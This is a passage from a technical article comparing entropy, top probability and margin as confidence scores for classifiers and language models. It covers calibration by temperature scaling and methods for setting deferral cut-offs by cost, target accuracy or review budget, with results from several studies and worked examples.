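Margin was clearly worse on all three measures. Entropy was clearly better only for Jaccard similarity, which gives credit for partly right answers. For exact match, the closest equivalent to ordinary classification, the difference was well within the margin of error. Entropy also tracked accuracy most consistently across data sets and methods. In the later journal version, *Estimating Multi-Label Expected Accuracy Using Labelset Distributions* (2025), Park and Read report that a combination of scores accurately estimated both exact match and Jaccard similarity.

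### Tests on image classifiers

Real classifiers rarely produce exactly the right probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. Entropy could therefore do better than the top probability, but this has to be tested.

Kuboyama compared entropy, top probability and margin on ten image classifiers. These were five types of network, each trained once on a 10-class dataset and once on a 100-class dataset. For each classifier, the three scores ranked the same predictions on 10,000 test photographs, so only the order differed. Kuboyama evaluated each ranking by AUGRC, the corrected area under the risk-coverage curve. Among the first four classifiers tested, each score came first at least once.

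Kuboyama mainly studied how many correct labels are needed to identify the best score. Identifying it with certainty took 68% to 91% of the labels, and finding a score guaranteed to be within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC took 50% to 67%. These standards are demanding because the result must hold whatever the remaining labels are. Still, the results suggest that a small advantage on a small labelled sample is weak evidence for preferring one score.

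In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested classifiers with 1,000 classes on difficult images, including blurred or noisy photographs, unusual natural photographs, and drawings. Such images can make the top probability unreliable, so a score that uses the whole distribution might help. Two of the scores they tested do this: GEN, a generalised form of entropy, and Doctor, which is based on the squares of the class probabilities. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 77 sets of difficult images.

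| Score | ViT-B/16 network | ConvNeXt-B network | EfficientNet-B4 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Doctor | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| GEN | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.803 |

Neither score beat the top probability on average. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary Shannon entropy, because both scores differ from it. GEN gives more weight to very small probabilities than Shannon entropy does, and these may be mostly noise when there are 1,000 classes.

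Shin and Kim improved on the top probability by adding information from outside the class probabilities. Their method, CANARY, also checks whether the network's internal representation of an image resembles those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. This raised AUROC slightly, by 0.001 to 0.009, for the three networks in the table. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat the top probability in 379 of 385 AUROC comparisons.

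A team with its own labelled cases can check whether entropy adds anything to the top probability. It can group cases with similar top probabilities and see whether the mistakes in each group tend to have higher entropy than the correct answers. If they don't, the top probability is enough.

### Content moderation with language models

*LLM Performance Predictors* compared the three scores on automated content moderation and also tested a learned score that combines several signals. Seven language models judged English texts for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The same seven and two others judged short videos in 12 languages, in three categories: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. For each category, a model could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition".

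The learned score combined the probability-based signals with the model's stated confidence and a flag for each type of "inconclusive" answer. The researchers trained it on about 3,500 text cases and 800 video cases where they knew whether the model had been right. They then tested every score on about 900 text judgements, 150 of them wrong, and about 300 video judgements, 45 of them wrong. The table gives the AUROC on text.

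| Language model | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.935 |
| gpt-4o | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.876 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.898 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.863 |
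| Qwen3-14B | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.921 |

Entropy, top probability and margin gave nearly identical results. This is probably because the models were mostly choosing between "yes" and "no", and with two classes the three scores rank cases in the same order. The learned score did better for every model, though the gain ranged from almost nothing for gpt-4o to 0.10 for gpt-4o-mini.

The study also estimated costs, assuming that a human review costs about 0.64 times as much as a missed mistake. For gpt-4o-mini on text, deferring by entropy or top probability cost $138, deferring by margin cost $132, and never deferring cost $127. Deferring by the learned score cost $38.

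The $38 makes the saving look much larger than it was. The study's formula adds a cost for each missed mistake but also subtracts the cost of each mistake caught, so it counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice. To avoid this, the last column below gives the number of missed mistakes plus 0.64 times the number of reviews. The numbers of mistakes caught follow from the study's published results.

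| gpt-4o-mini on text | Cases deferred | Mistakes caught, out of 150 | Published cost | Cost without double counting, in missed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never deferring | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Deferring by entropy | 339 | 117 | $138 | 250 |
| Deferring by learned score | 148 | 105 | $38 | 140 |

On this count, compared with never deferring, the learned score lowers the total cost by about 7%, while entropy raises it by two-thirds. At this review cost, a review is worthwhile only if the case is more than 64% likely to be wrong. Only 35% of the cases deferred by entropy were wrong, compared with 71% of those deferred by the learned score. Entropy caught more mistakes but needed more than twice as many reviews. Where mistakes cost far more than reviews, as they often do in medicine, deferring by entropy could still be worthwhile.

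The learned score did less well on video. The three simple scores again had nearly the same AUROC, differing by less than 0.004 for every model. The learned score beat them for only three of the nine models, and for gemini-2.5-flash-lite it was much worse, at 0.68 against 0.75. For two models, deferring with the learned score was more expensive than never deferring, even at the published costs, which are too favourable to deferral. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a content moderation company with a commercial interest in methods like the learned score. The text results still show that extra signals can help much more than switching between entropy, top probability and margin.

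### Choosing cases for a limited expert budget

High entropy can mean that the classifier hasn't learned to classify the case or that experts disagree about it. If experts are evenly split, sending the case to one of them may only replace the classifier's prediction with one person's opinion.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tried to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A language model predicted how the 100 answers would divide, and the system already had between zero and ten of those answers for each pair. The task was to choose the 10% of pairs for which more human answers would improve the predictions most.

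Lail's method estimated how much of the entropy came from the system's lack of knowledge and how much came from disagreement between people. More answers could reduce only the first part. The table shows the total reduction in error, where error is the difference between the predicted and actual shares of the three answers.

| How the pairs were chosen | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
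| Fewest existing human answers | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the model's prediction | 8.2 |

Choosing by entropy was no better than choosing at random. When the budget rose from 10% to 20%, the ignorance score's lead over entropy grew from 6.8 to 12.8. However, the ignorance score did not clearly beat the much simpler rule of choosing the pairs with the fewest human answers. Lail's planned main test used a closely related score, which also beat entropy, but by a margin that could have been due to chance.

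The experiment measured how well the system predicted a division of opinion, not how often it chose the right class, and it did not include top probability or margin. However, those scores share entropy's weakness, because they give a 50/50 prediction the same value whether it reflects ignorance or an accurate forecast that people will split evenly.

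## Calibrating the probabilities before using a cut-off

Many classifiers give their answers probabilities that are too high, so a cut-off that looks strict lets through many mistakes. Calibration corrects the probabilities using cases whose answers are known, and it should happen before computing entropy or choosing a cut-off.

### Why classifiers are overconfident

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average top probability was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average top probability was far above its accuracy.

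The likely cause is that training minimises log loss, the −log p penalty described earlier. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the network's probabilities towards 100%. The network then gives similarly high probabilities to new cases, where it is wrong more often. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose, because the network's probabilities got worse even as its answers improved.

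Language models have a further source of overconfidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) summarises research showing that they are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and reasoning in writing before answering both make their calibration worse. According to Xie and colleagues, reinforcement learning has this effect because it raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. Even an answer that is only slightly better than the alternatives gains probability with each update, until its probability is close to 1.

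Xie and colleagues then trained one such model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of correct answers using ordinary log loss. The typical gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Its confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.806 to 0.879. The training examples covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

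### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of this gap is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the cases into bins by top probability, find the difference between average top probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{\text{bins}} \frac{\text{cases in bin}}{\text{all cases}} \times \left|\,\text{accuracy in bin} - \text{average top probability in bin}\,\right|$$

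Here is an invented example with 100 cases.

| Top probability | Cases | Average top probability | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| ECE | | | | | 0.11 |

The result depends on how the cases are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of cases, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Within a bin, overconfident and underconfident cases can cancel out, and one badly wrong prediction barely affects the average.

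Another weakness of ECE here is that it checks only the top probability, while entropy uses all of them. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more suitable measure, which subtracts the average entropy from the average log loss. Since entropy is the expected log loss when the probabilities are right, the difference should be about zero for a calibrated classifier. A positive value indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence, which ECE does not distinguish. However, a poorly calibrated classifier can also score zero, because overconfidence on some cases can offset underconfidence on others.

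### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to calibrate a classifier. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on, and record its raw scores for them.
2. Try different values of T. For each one, divide the raw scores by T, apply softmax and compute the average log loss.
3. Keep the T with the lowest average log loss.
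4. For every new case, divide the raw scores by this T, apply softmax and compute the entropy.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 labelled cases raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 for its three classes. The first class is correct in 67 of them, the second in 24 and the third in 9. The best temperature is then almost exactly 2.

| | Original scores: 4, 2, 0 | Divided by 2: 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
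| Entropy confidence | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Average log loss | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Average entropy | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the predicted class stays the same. Its stated chance of being right falls from 87% to a realistic 67%.

The last two figures in the right-hand column match because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, average log loss always equals average entropy at the best temperature. Sumler and colleagues' measure is therefore zero on the cases used for fitting. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that raising the temperature never lowers a case's entropy.

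If only the probabilities are available, raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives the same result as scaling the raw scores. For T = 2, the first step is to take square roots. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has temperature scaling built in, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) provides code for fitting T and computing ECE.

The calibration set must include some cases that the classifier gets wrong. If it gets every case right, which can happen by chance in a small set, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and fitting T pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1 in every case. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting T go below 1, so that calibration can't make the classifier more confident than it was.

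In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the deep network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fits about 10,000 numbers instead of one, raised it to 25.5% because the 5,000 calibration images were too few. A single temperature can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about moles and underconfident about melanoma, so the dangerous classes are worth checking separately.

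Calibration can change which cases a cut-off defers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier in the example keeps these cases before scaling and defers them afterwards, although scaling adds no information about them. For the same reason, a cut-off copied from one model to another can defer far more or far fewer cases than intended, even when the classes are identical. The cut-off must be set again whenever the model or its temperature changes.

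### Scale and ordering

A confidence score can be too high or too low, or it can rank wrong answers above right ones. A score can have one of these faults without the other. For example, a classifier that is right 67% of the time and gives every answer a top probability of 67% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its score is useless for choosing which cases to defer because every case gets the same score.

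Temperature scaling corrects the scale of the probabilities and mostly preserves the order in which they rank cases. It can change that order only when there are three or more classes. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example in which the top probabilities of two cases swap order as the temperature T rises from 1 to 3, but they argue that such swaps are rare.

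Their argument concerns the top probability, and entropy can behave differently. For example, a case with probabilities of 0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025 has an entropy confidence of 0.71, while one with 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 has 0.57. A temperature of 2 changes the first case's probabilities to 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which lowers its entropy confidence to 0.24, and leaves the second case unchanged. The first case now has the lower entropy confidence, although its answer is still more likely to be right. Anyone deferring by entropy should therefore compare the risk-coverage curves before and after calibration.

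Some other calibration methods preserve less of the order of the cases. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the same value, so the choice between the cases in that bin becomes arbitrary.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all of them but hardly reduced the gap between their risk-coverage curves and the ideal ones. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most. In further tests on corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital, the curves moved further from the ideal. Fitting a temperature on the original data does not prevent this.

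### Averaging before taking the entropy

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network starts from different random values, so the networks tend to make somewhat different mistakes. The ensemble's probability for each class is the average of the networks' probabilities for that class, and the entropy is computed from these averages.

Averaging the networks' probabilities before calculating the entropy confidence can give a different result from averaging their confidences. Suppose one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while another gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Each has an entropy confidence of 0.90, so averaging the confidences also gives 0.90 and hides the networks' disagreement. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with an entropy confidence of 0.32. If both networks had favoured the same class,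 the confidence would have stayed at 0.90. One network alone would give a confidence of 0.90 in both cases, so an ensemble can improve the ordering of cases by confidence.

Dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. It randomly switches off parts of a network, normally only during training. If it stays on afterwards, the network gives slightly different probabilities on each run, and these can be averaged in the same way. However, all the runs use one trained network, so they are likely to share many of its mistakes.

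Averaging can also make calibration worse, as it did in Albzour and Lam's Pap smear study. A sensible order is therefore to average the probabilities, fit a temperature to the averaged probabilities, and then compute the entropy.

### MedBayes-Lite

MedBayes-Lite, the method for clinical language models, follows this sequence. It averages 15 dropout runs, applies temperature scaling and then computes confidence from entropy. Its developers tested it on three sets of medical questions.

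| Question set | Type of question | Test questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Medical entrance exams, four options | 3,683 | PubMedBERT and BioBERT, both trained on MedMCQA |
| MedQA-USMLE | US licensing-style exams, four options | 973 | The same two models, without further training |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, based on research abstracts | 350 | Four models trained on PubMedQA |

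The next table gives the results for PubMedBERT on MedMCQA. A "harmful error" is a wrong answer, given with a confidence of at least 0.8, to a question that keyword rules classed as high-severity, for example because it mentioned a diagnosis or a drug dose.

| Method | ECE | Retained accuracy, cut-off 0.7 | Coverage, cut-off 0.7 | Harmful errors | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
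| Original model | 0.255 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.056 | 0.376 |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.081 | 0.721 | 0.217 | 0.012 | 0.375 |
| Dropout averaging only | 0.087 | 0.723 | 0.200 | 0.009 | 0.392 |
| MedBayes-Lite | 0.023 | 0.818 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.392 |

Retained accuracy rose from 57% to 82% because the model answered far fewer questions. The original model kept about 1,990 questions and got about 850 of them wrong. MedBayes-Lite kept about 370 and got about 67 wrong, leaving about 3,300 for a person. AURC, which measures how well the confidence scores rank the answers, did not improve, and the risk-coverage curves nearly coincide. A higher cut-off on the original model would therefore have produced a similar result. Calibration made a score of 0.7 mean roughly what it appears to mean. Temperature scaling alone achieved most of this improvement, without the extra runs.

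The cut-offs in this table are probably top probabilities, although the paper defines its deferral rule using entropy confidence. The results section uses only the word "confidence". With four options, an entropy confidence of 0.7 requires a top probability of at least 85%, so a well-calibrated model should get around nine in ten of the kept answers right, but MedBayes-Lite got 82%. In a wider test on MedMCQA, cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 gave retained accuracies of 60%, 71% and 80%, which is what calibrated top probabilities would produce. A hospital that applied a cut-off of 0.7 to entropy confidence should expect coverage below the reported 10%.

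ECE can be misleading on its own, as a test of different dropout rates shows. MedBayes-Lite normally switches off 20% of the affected parts of the network in each run. At 50%, dropout averaging gave PubMedBERT an ECE of 0.010, the best in the test. But its accuracy over all questions fell from 47% to 33%, and no answer reached the cut-off of 0.7.

#### Unfamiliar questions

The developers consider the results under distribution shift their strongest. Without MedBayes-Lite, the models trained on MedMCQA made confident errors on about 21% of the high-severity questions in MedQA-USMLE. MedBayes-Lite reduced this to 0.2% for PubMedBERT and to zero for BioBERT. Calibration still got worse on the new questions, but PubMedBERT's ECE rose by 0.026 instead of 0.070.

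Almost all of this safety came from deferring questions. At a cut-off of 0.7, PubMedBERT kept 2.6% of the questions, or about 25, and got 54% of them right. BioBERT kept 0.2%, or about two. Its original version was right on only 29% of the questions it kept, barely better than guessing among four options, so deferring nearly everything was the right result. Because the models kept so few questions, the experiment provides little evidence of how reliable the kept answers would be under distribution shift.

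The method also missed some changes that a clinician would notice. When the developers altered numbers such as vital signs in 300 MedMCQA questions, average confidence hardly changed. Adding a contradictory symptom lowered it by only 0.033.

#### Models that were already calibrated

On PubMedQA, the four models had an ECE of 0.060 to 0.075 before any correction and made no harmful errors. MedBayes-Lite barely changed calibration and made AURC slightly worse for all four. Ensembles improved AURC for every model, for example from 0.376 to 0.345 for BioBERT. This agrees with Rabanser and Papernot's results on CIFAR-100.

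In a speed test on a similar model, an ensemble of five networks needed 2.85 GB of memory, compared with 0.43 GB for one network with dropout. The drawback of dropout is running time, since ten runs took almost twice as long as one and 50 runs took about nine times as long.

#### Repeated answers that agree on the wrong choice

The developers also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generative model, on 200 questions from each set. They asked each question several times and used the agreement between the answers as the confidence score. On PubMedQA, the model was right 52.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.445 and a harmful-error rate of 36%. It often repeated the same wrong answer.

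Temperature scaling can't correct unanimous answers. If all the samples choose one class, that class has probability 1 and the others have 0, and raising these values to any positive power leaves them unchanged. A better approach is to measure how often unanimous answers are right on labelled cases, and use that proportion as the probability of the chosen class.

Asking the model to state its confidence gave a lower ECE on all three question sets, including 0.167 on PubMedQA. The harmful-error rate fell to 11% on PubMedQA but hardly changed on the other two sets.

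No clinicians took part in these tests, and nobody answered the deferred questions. The study therefore measures retained accuracy but not system accuracy. At 10% coverage, system accuracy would depend almost entirely on the people handling the other 90% of questions.

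## Setting the cut-off by cost, target accuracy or percentage

A cut-off chosen because it sounds strict can waste most of the experts' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. It sends a case to a person if the top probability is below 0.90 or the margin is below 0.10, both hand-picked values. In a test on 270 images, the margin rule added no cases to those already sent by the top-probability rule.

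| Top probability | Images | Wrong answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | A person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | A person |
| 0.90 or higher | 33 | 0 | The classifier |

People had to review 237 of the 270 images to catch two errors. The network was underconfident. In the middle group its average top probability was 80%, yet every answer was right. With a cut-off of 0.60, people would have caught both errors by reviewing 14 images. The validation images couldn't have shown this, because the network classified all of them correctly, and two errors on the test images are too few to justify a new cut-off. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya recommend resetting the values on representative factory data.

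A cut-off can instead be based on the cost of mistakes and reviews, a required accuracy, or the share of cases that experts can handle.

| Basis | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Labelled cases, the experts' accuracy, and the cost of a review relative to an error | Costs are known and the number of reviews can vary |
| Target accuracy | Labelled cases, usually hundreds or more | A contract or regulation limits errors in automatic decisions |
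| Percentage | Confidence scores, but no labels | The experts have a fixed amount of time |

The labelled cases should be ones that played no part in training the classifier or fitting its temperature.

### By cost

Let p be the model's chance of being right about a case, h the expert's accuracy on such cases, r the cost of a review and e the cost of an error. If the model keeps the case, the expected cost is (1 − p)e. If an expert decides it, the cost is r for the review plus (1 − h)e for the expert's possible mistake. Deferring is cheaper when

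$$r + (1-h)e < (1-p)e$$

Dividing by e and rearranging gives

$$p < h - \frac{r}{e}$$

Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and experts are right 95% of the time. Deferring a case then costs $10 on average, made up of $5 for the review and $5 for the 5% chance of an expert error. Keeping a case costs $15 on average if the model has an 85% chance of being right, and $7 if it has a 93% chance. The two options cost the same when the model's chance of being right is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so that is the cut-off.

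With perfect experts, h is 1 and this is Chow's rule. In practice, h should be the experts' accuracy on the cases they will receive, which are harder than average. If they are right on 80% of those cases, the cut-off in the example falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

The line refers to the chance of being right, which entropy confidence does not measure. Labelled cases provide the conversion:

1. Compute the entropy confidence of each labelled case.
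2. Group the cases by score and find the model's accuracy in each group.
3. Put the cut-off where the accuracy of the groups crosses the line.

This invented example has 2,000 labelled cases. The last column gives the total cost of errors and reviews if the cut-off is at the bottom of that row's group.

| Entropy confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1,000 | 990 | 99% | $11,000 |
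| 0.8 to 0.9 | 400 | 384 | 96% | $8,600 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 250 | 230 | 92% | $8,100 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 129 | 86% | $8,700 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 78 | 78% | $9,900 |
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 55% | $13,400 |

The cut-off is a score of 0.7 because accuracy crosses 0.90 there. This cut-off also has the lowest total cost, and it defers 350 cases (17.5%) to human experts. Choosing the cut-off from observed accuracy works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

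The 0.90 line applies to the model's accuracy on each group of cases separately, not to its overall accuracy. The model is right on 93.3% of all 2,000 cases, but any group on which its accuracy is below 0.90 is still worth deferring. Letting the model keep every case would cost $13,400.

Small groups give rough estimates of accuracy. If the classifier gets 230 of 250 cases right in the group just above the cut-off, the group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 95%, so the group might belong on the other side. Putting it on the wrong side does little harm, because the loss per case is proportional to the gap between the group's true accuracy and the break-even accuracy. If the true accuracy were 88%, keeping the group's cases would waste $2 each.

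It can be hard to assign meaningful costs to errors and deferrals. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot, which may make an error or interrupt the driver by handing back control. They propose fixing an acceptable error rate instead.

### By target accuracy

A requirement might be that no more than 5% of the automatic decisions are wrong. A cut-off chosen in the obvious way, as the lowest one at which the kept labelled cases have an error rate of 5% or less, often fails to meet this requirement.

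Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method in simulations. They chose each cut-off using 200 labelled cases and checked it on 5,000 new ones. The error rate on the new cases exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of the trials, depending on how common errors were overall. One reason is that a small sample can have a low error rate by chance. Another is that choosing the lowest passing cut-off from many candidates makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by chance.

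A confidence bound allows for luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound answers the question of how high the true error rate could be, given the errors observed. If k of the m kept cases are wrong, the bound is the value of u that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} u^j (1-u)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is u. The right-hand side, δ, is the accepted risk that the bound falls below the true error rate, often 5%. At that setting, 2 errors in 100 kept cases give an observed error rate of 2% but a bound of 6.2%, so this sample doesn't establish that the true rate is below 5%. Even with no errors, establishing a limit of 5% takes 59 kept cases, a limit of 1% takes 299 and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

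Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses this bound to set a cut-off on entropy:

1. Before looking at any labels in the calibration set, list the candidate cut-offs. Gogulapati took 21, evenly spaced through the ranking of a separate set of images.
2. Divide δ by the number of candidates, to allow for testing several.
3. For each candidate, count the kept cases and the errors among them, and compute the bound.
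4. Of the candidates whose bound is within the target, choose the one that keeps the most cases. If none qualifies, defer everything.

If the calibration cases and the future cases are independent random draws from the same population, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate among kept cases is within the target. This guarantee applies to the long-run average, so the error rate on a particular day or for a particular type of case can still exceed the target.

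Gogulapati tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using a network with 92.9% accuracy. The target was an error rate of at most 5%.

| Labelled calibration images | Share of test images kept |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

More labels tighten the bound, which allows a lower cut-off. Top probability gave almost the same coverage as entropy at every sample size.

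With 1,000 labelled images, the error rate on the kept test images was only 2.05%. A lower cut-off that kept 94.0% of the images also met the target, with an error rate of 4.45%. The cut-off chosen under the guarantee therefore deferred about 900 more of the 10,000 test images than turned out to be necessary. This was partly because Gogulapati divided δ by 315 instead of 21, so that a single guarantee would cover all five scores and three sample sizes in the study.

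Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method tests fewer candidate cut-offs. It repeatedly halves the range in which the best cut-off could lie, so 5,000 labelled cases require only 13 tests. With a target error rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, it kept 78.6% of the test photographs and had an error rate of 0.92% on them. But the upper bound they report on the error rate, 0.99% at 99.9% confidence, looks too low, because roughly 31 errors among 3,900 kept calibration images imply a bound of nearly 1.5%.

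Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use another approach, from *Learn then Test* (2021). They test a strict cut-off first, then successively lower ones, and stop at the first failure. This method can choose a cut-off that is too low only if the first such cut-off in the sequence passes by luck. Each test can therefore use the full δ, rather than dividing it among the cut-offs, provided the order is fixed in advance.

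Some accuracy targets cannot be met. In Zhou and Wang's tests on recordings of machine sounds, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly that almost no cut-off could guarantee an error rate below 20%.

### By percentage

If the experts can review 200 of every 1,000 cases, the simplest policy is to defer the least confident 20%. When cases arrive in batches, this takes three steps:

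1. Compute the entropy confidence of every case in the batch.
2. Sort the cases from least to most confident.
3. Defer the first 20%, choosing at random among any cases that tie at the boundary.

When each case needs an immediate decision, there is no batch to sort, but a reference sample can supply the cut-off. With 5,000 recent cases, for example, the 1,000th-lowest score becomes the cut-off, and the system defers every new case that scores below it. The number of deferrals then varies from day to day. If the system handles 1,000 cases a day, a cut-off that defers 20% on average will defer between about 175 and 225 of them on most days, even if the kinds of cases don't change.

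Neither version needs labels, so a team can start on the first day. But a percentage doesn't show whether the reviews are worthwhile. In the earlier example with 2,000 cases, deferring 20% means 400 reviews. That covers the 350 cases below 0.7, plus 50 more on which the model is about 92% accurate, so a review costs more than it saves. Deferring only 5% covers the 100 cases below 0.5. The other 250 cases below 0.7 go unreviewed, although reviewing them would save $1,800 after review costs.

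Once a team has labels and cost estimates, it can treat the percentage as an upper limit. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) ranks cases by how much a review is expected to save, and defers from the top until the budget runs out or the expected saving reaches zero. Each review in this order is expected to save no more than the one before, so the expected saving on the last case reviewed shows whether more reviewers would pay for themselves.

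### Separate cut-offs for different answers

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two records describe the same person, Muric and Minton set two cut-offs on the probability of "yes". The system rejects cases below the lower cut-off, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to a reviewer. Their framework searches for the best pair of cut-offs given a limit on the number of reviews.

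If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the review band is centred on a probability of 0.5, where errors are most likely and review helps most. With two classes, a single cut-off on entropy produces exactly this symmetrical band.

The band shifts if the aim is different, such as maximising F1, a common measure that balances the share of accepted matches that are real against the share of real matches that the system finds. Without any review, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. If the best F1 is 0.8, for example, the cut-off is 0.4. The most useful cases to review then lie around a lower probability, and the band may be lopsided.

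The framework's default objective needs replacing before use. It counts only the real matches that the system accepts, so accepting every pair automatically would maximise it without any review. Muric and Minton mention the total number of correct decisions as an alternative, and an objective based on costs would also work.

They tried the framework on their own record-matching system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to reviewers. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they could not measure F1 directly and instead calculated it from the model's own probabilities, assuming that these were calibrated and that the reviewers made no mistakes.

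#### When one error is much worse than the other

Yu and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon (above 18°C). In their main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. If reviewers are always right, a "safe" prediction should go to review when its chance of being wrong is above 1/100, and a "warm" prediction when that chance is above 1/3.

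The review band therefore runs from a 1% to a 67% probability of a warm day. No single entropy cut-off can produce this band, because its limits correspond to entropy confidences of 0.92 for "safe" predictions and 0.08 for "warm" ones. The system needs a separate cut-off for each answer.

Without any reviews, an automatic rule adjusted for these costs had an average cost of 0.596 per day over 1,208 test days. Using the model's own confidence to send 31% of days to a reviewer lowered this to 0.416. A separate model, trained to predict errors from six signals, sent 44% of days to review, and the average cost was 0.567. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, but it had to estimate risks of about 1% after training on only 1,195 examples. The costs were illustrative and the reviewers simulated, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the rules.

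Imperfect reviewers can reduce accuracy when costs are this unequal. The six-signal rule sent many "safe" predictions to reviewers because of a small chance of a high-cost miss, and the classifier was right on 93% of the days sent for review. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

#### Classes and groups

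The same reasoning applies to more than two classes. A skin-lesion classifier might need a stricter cut-off when it predicts "common mole" than when it predicts "melanoma", because a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm. The grouping method still works with a separate table for each predicted class. The groups must use the predicted class because the true class is unknown when the system decides whether to defer.

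Separate cut-offs also help when accuracy varies between groups. In a test on detecting AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang set one cut-off for all images, aiming for an error rate of at most 20%. Among the accepted images, the classifier got 0% to 2% wrong for the generators BigGAN and GLIDE, but 23% to 30% wrong for Midjourney and VQDM.

The difficulty is finding enough labels. Priye and colleagues calculated how many kept cases are needed for an 80% chance of establishing that the error rate is below 10%.

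| Number of groups | True error rate | Kept cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
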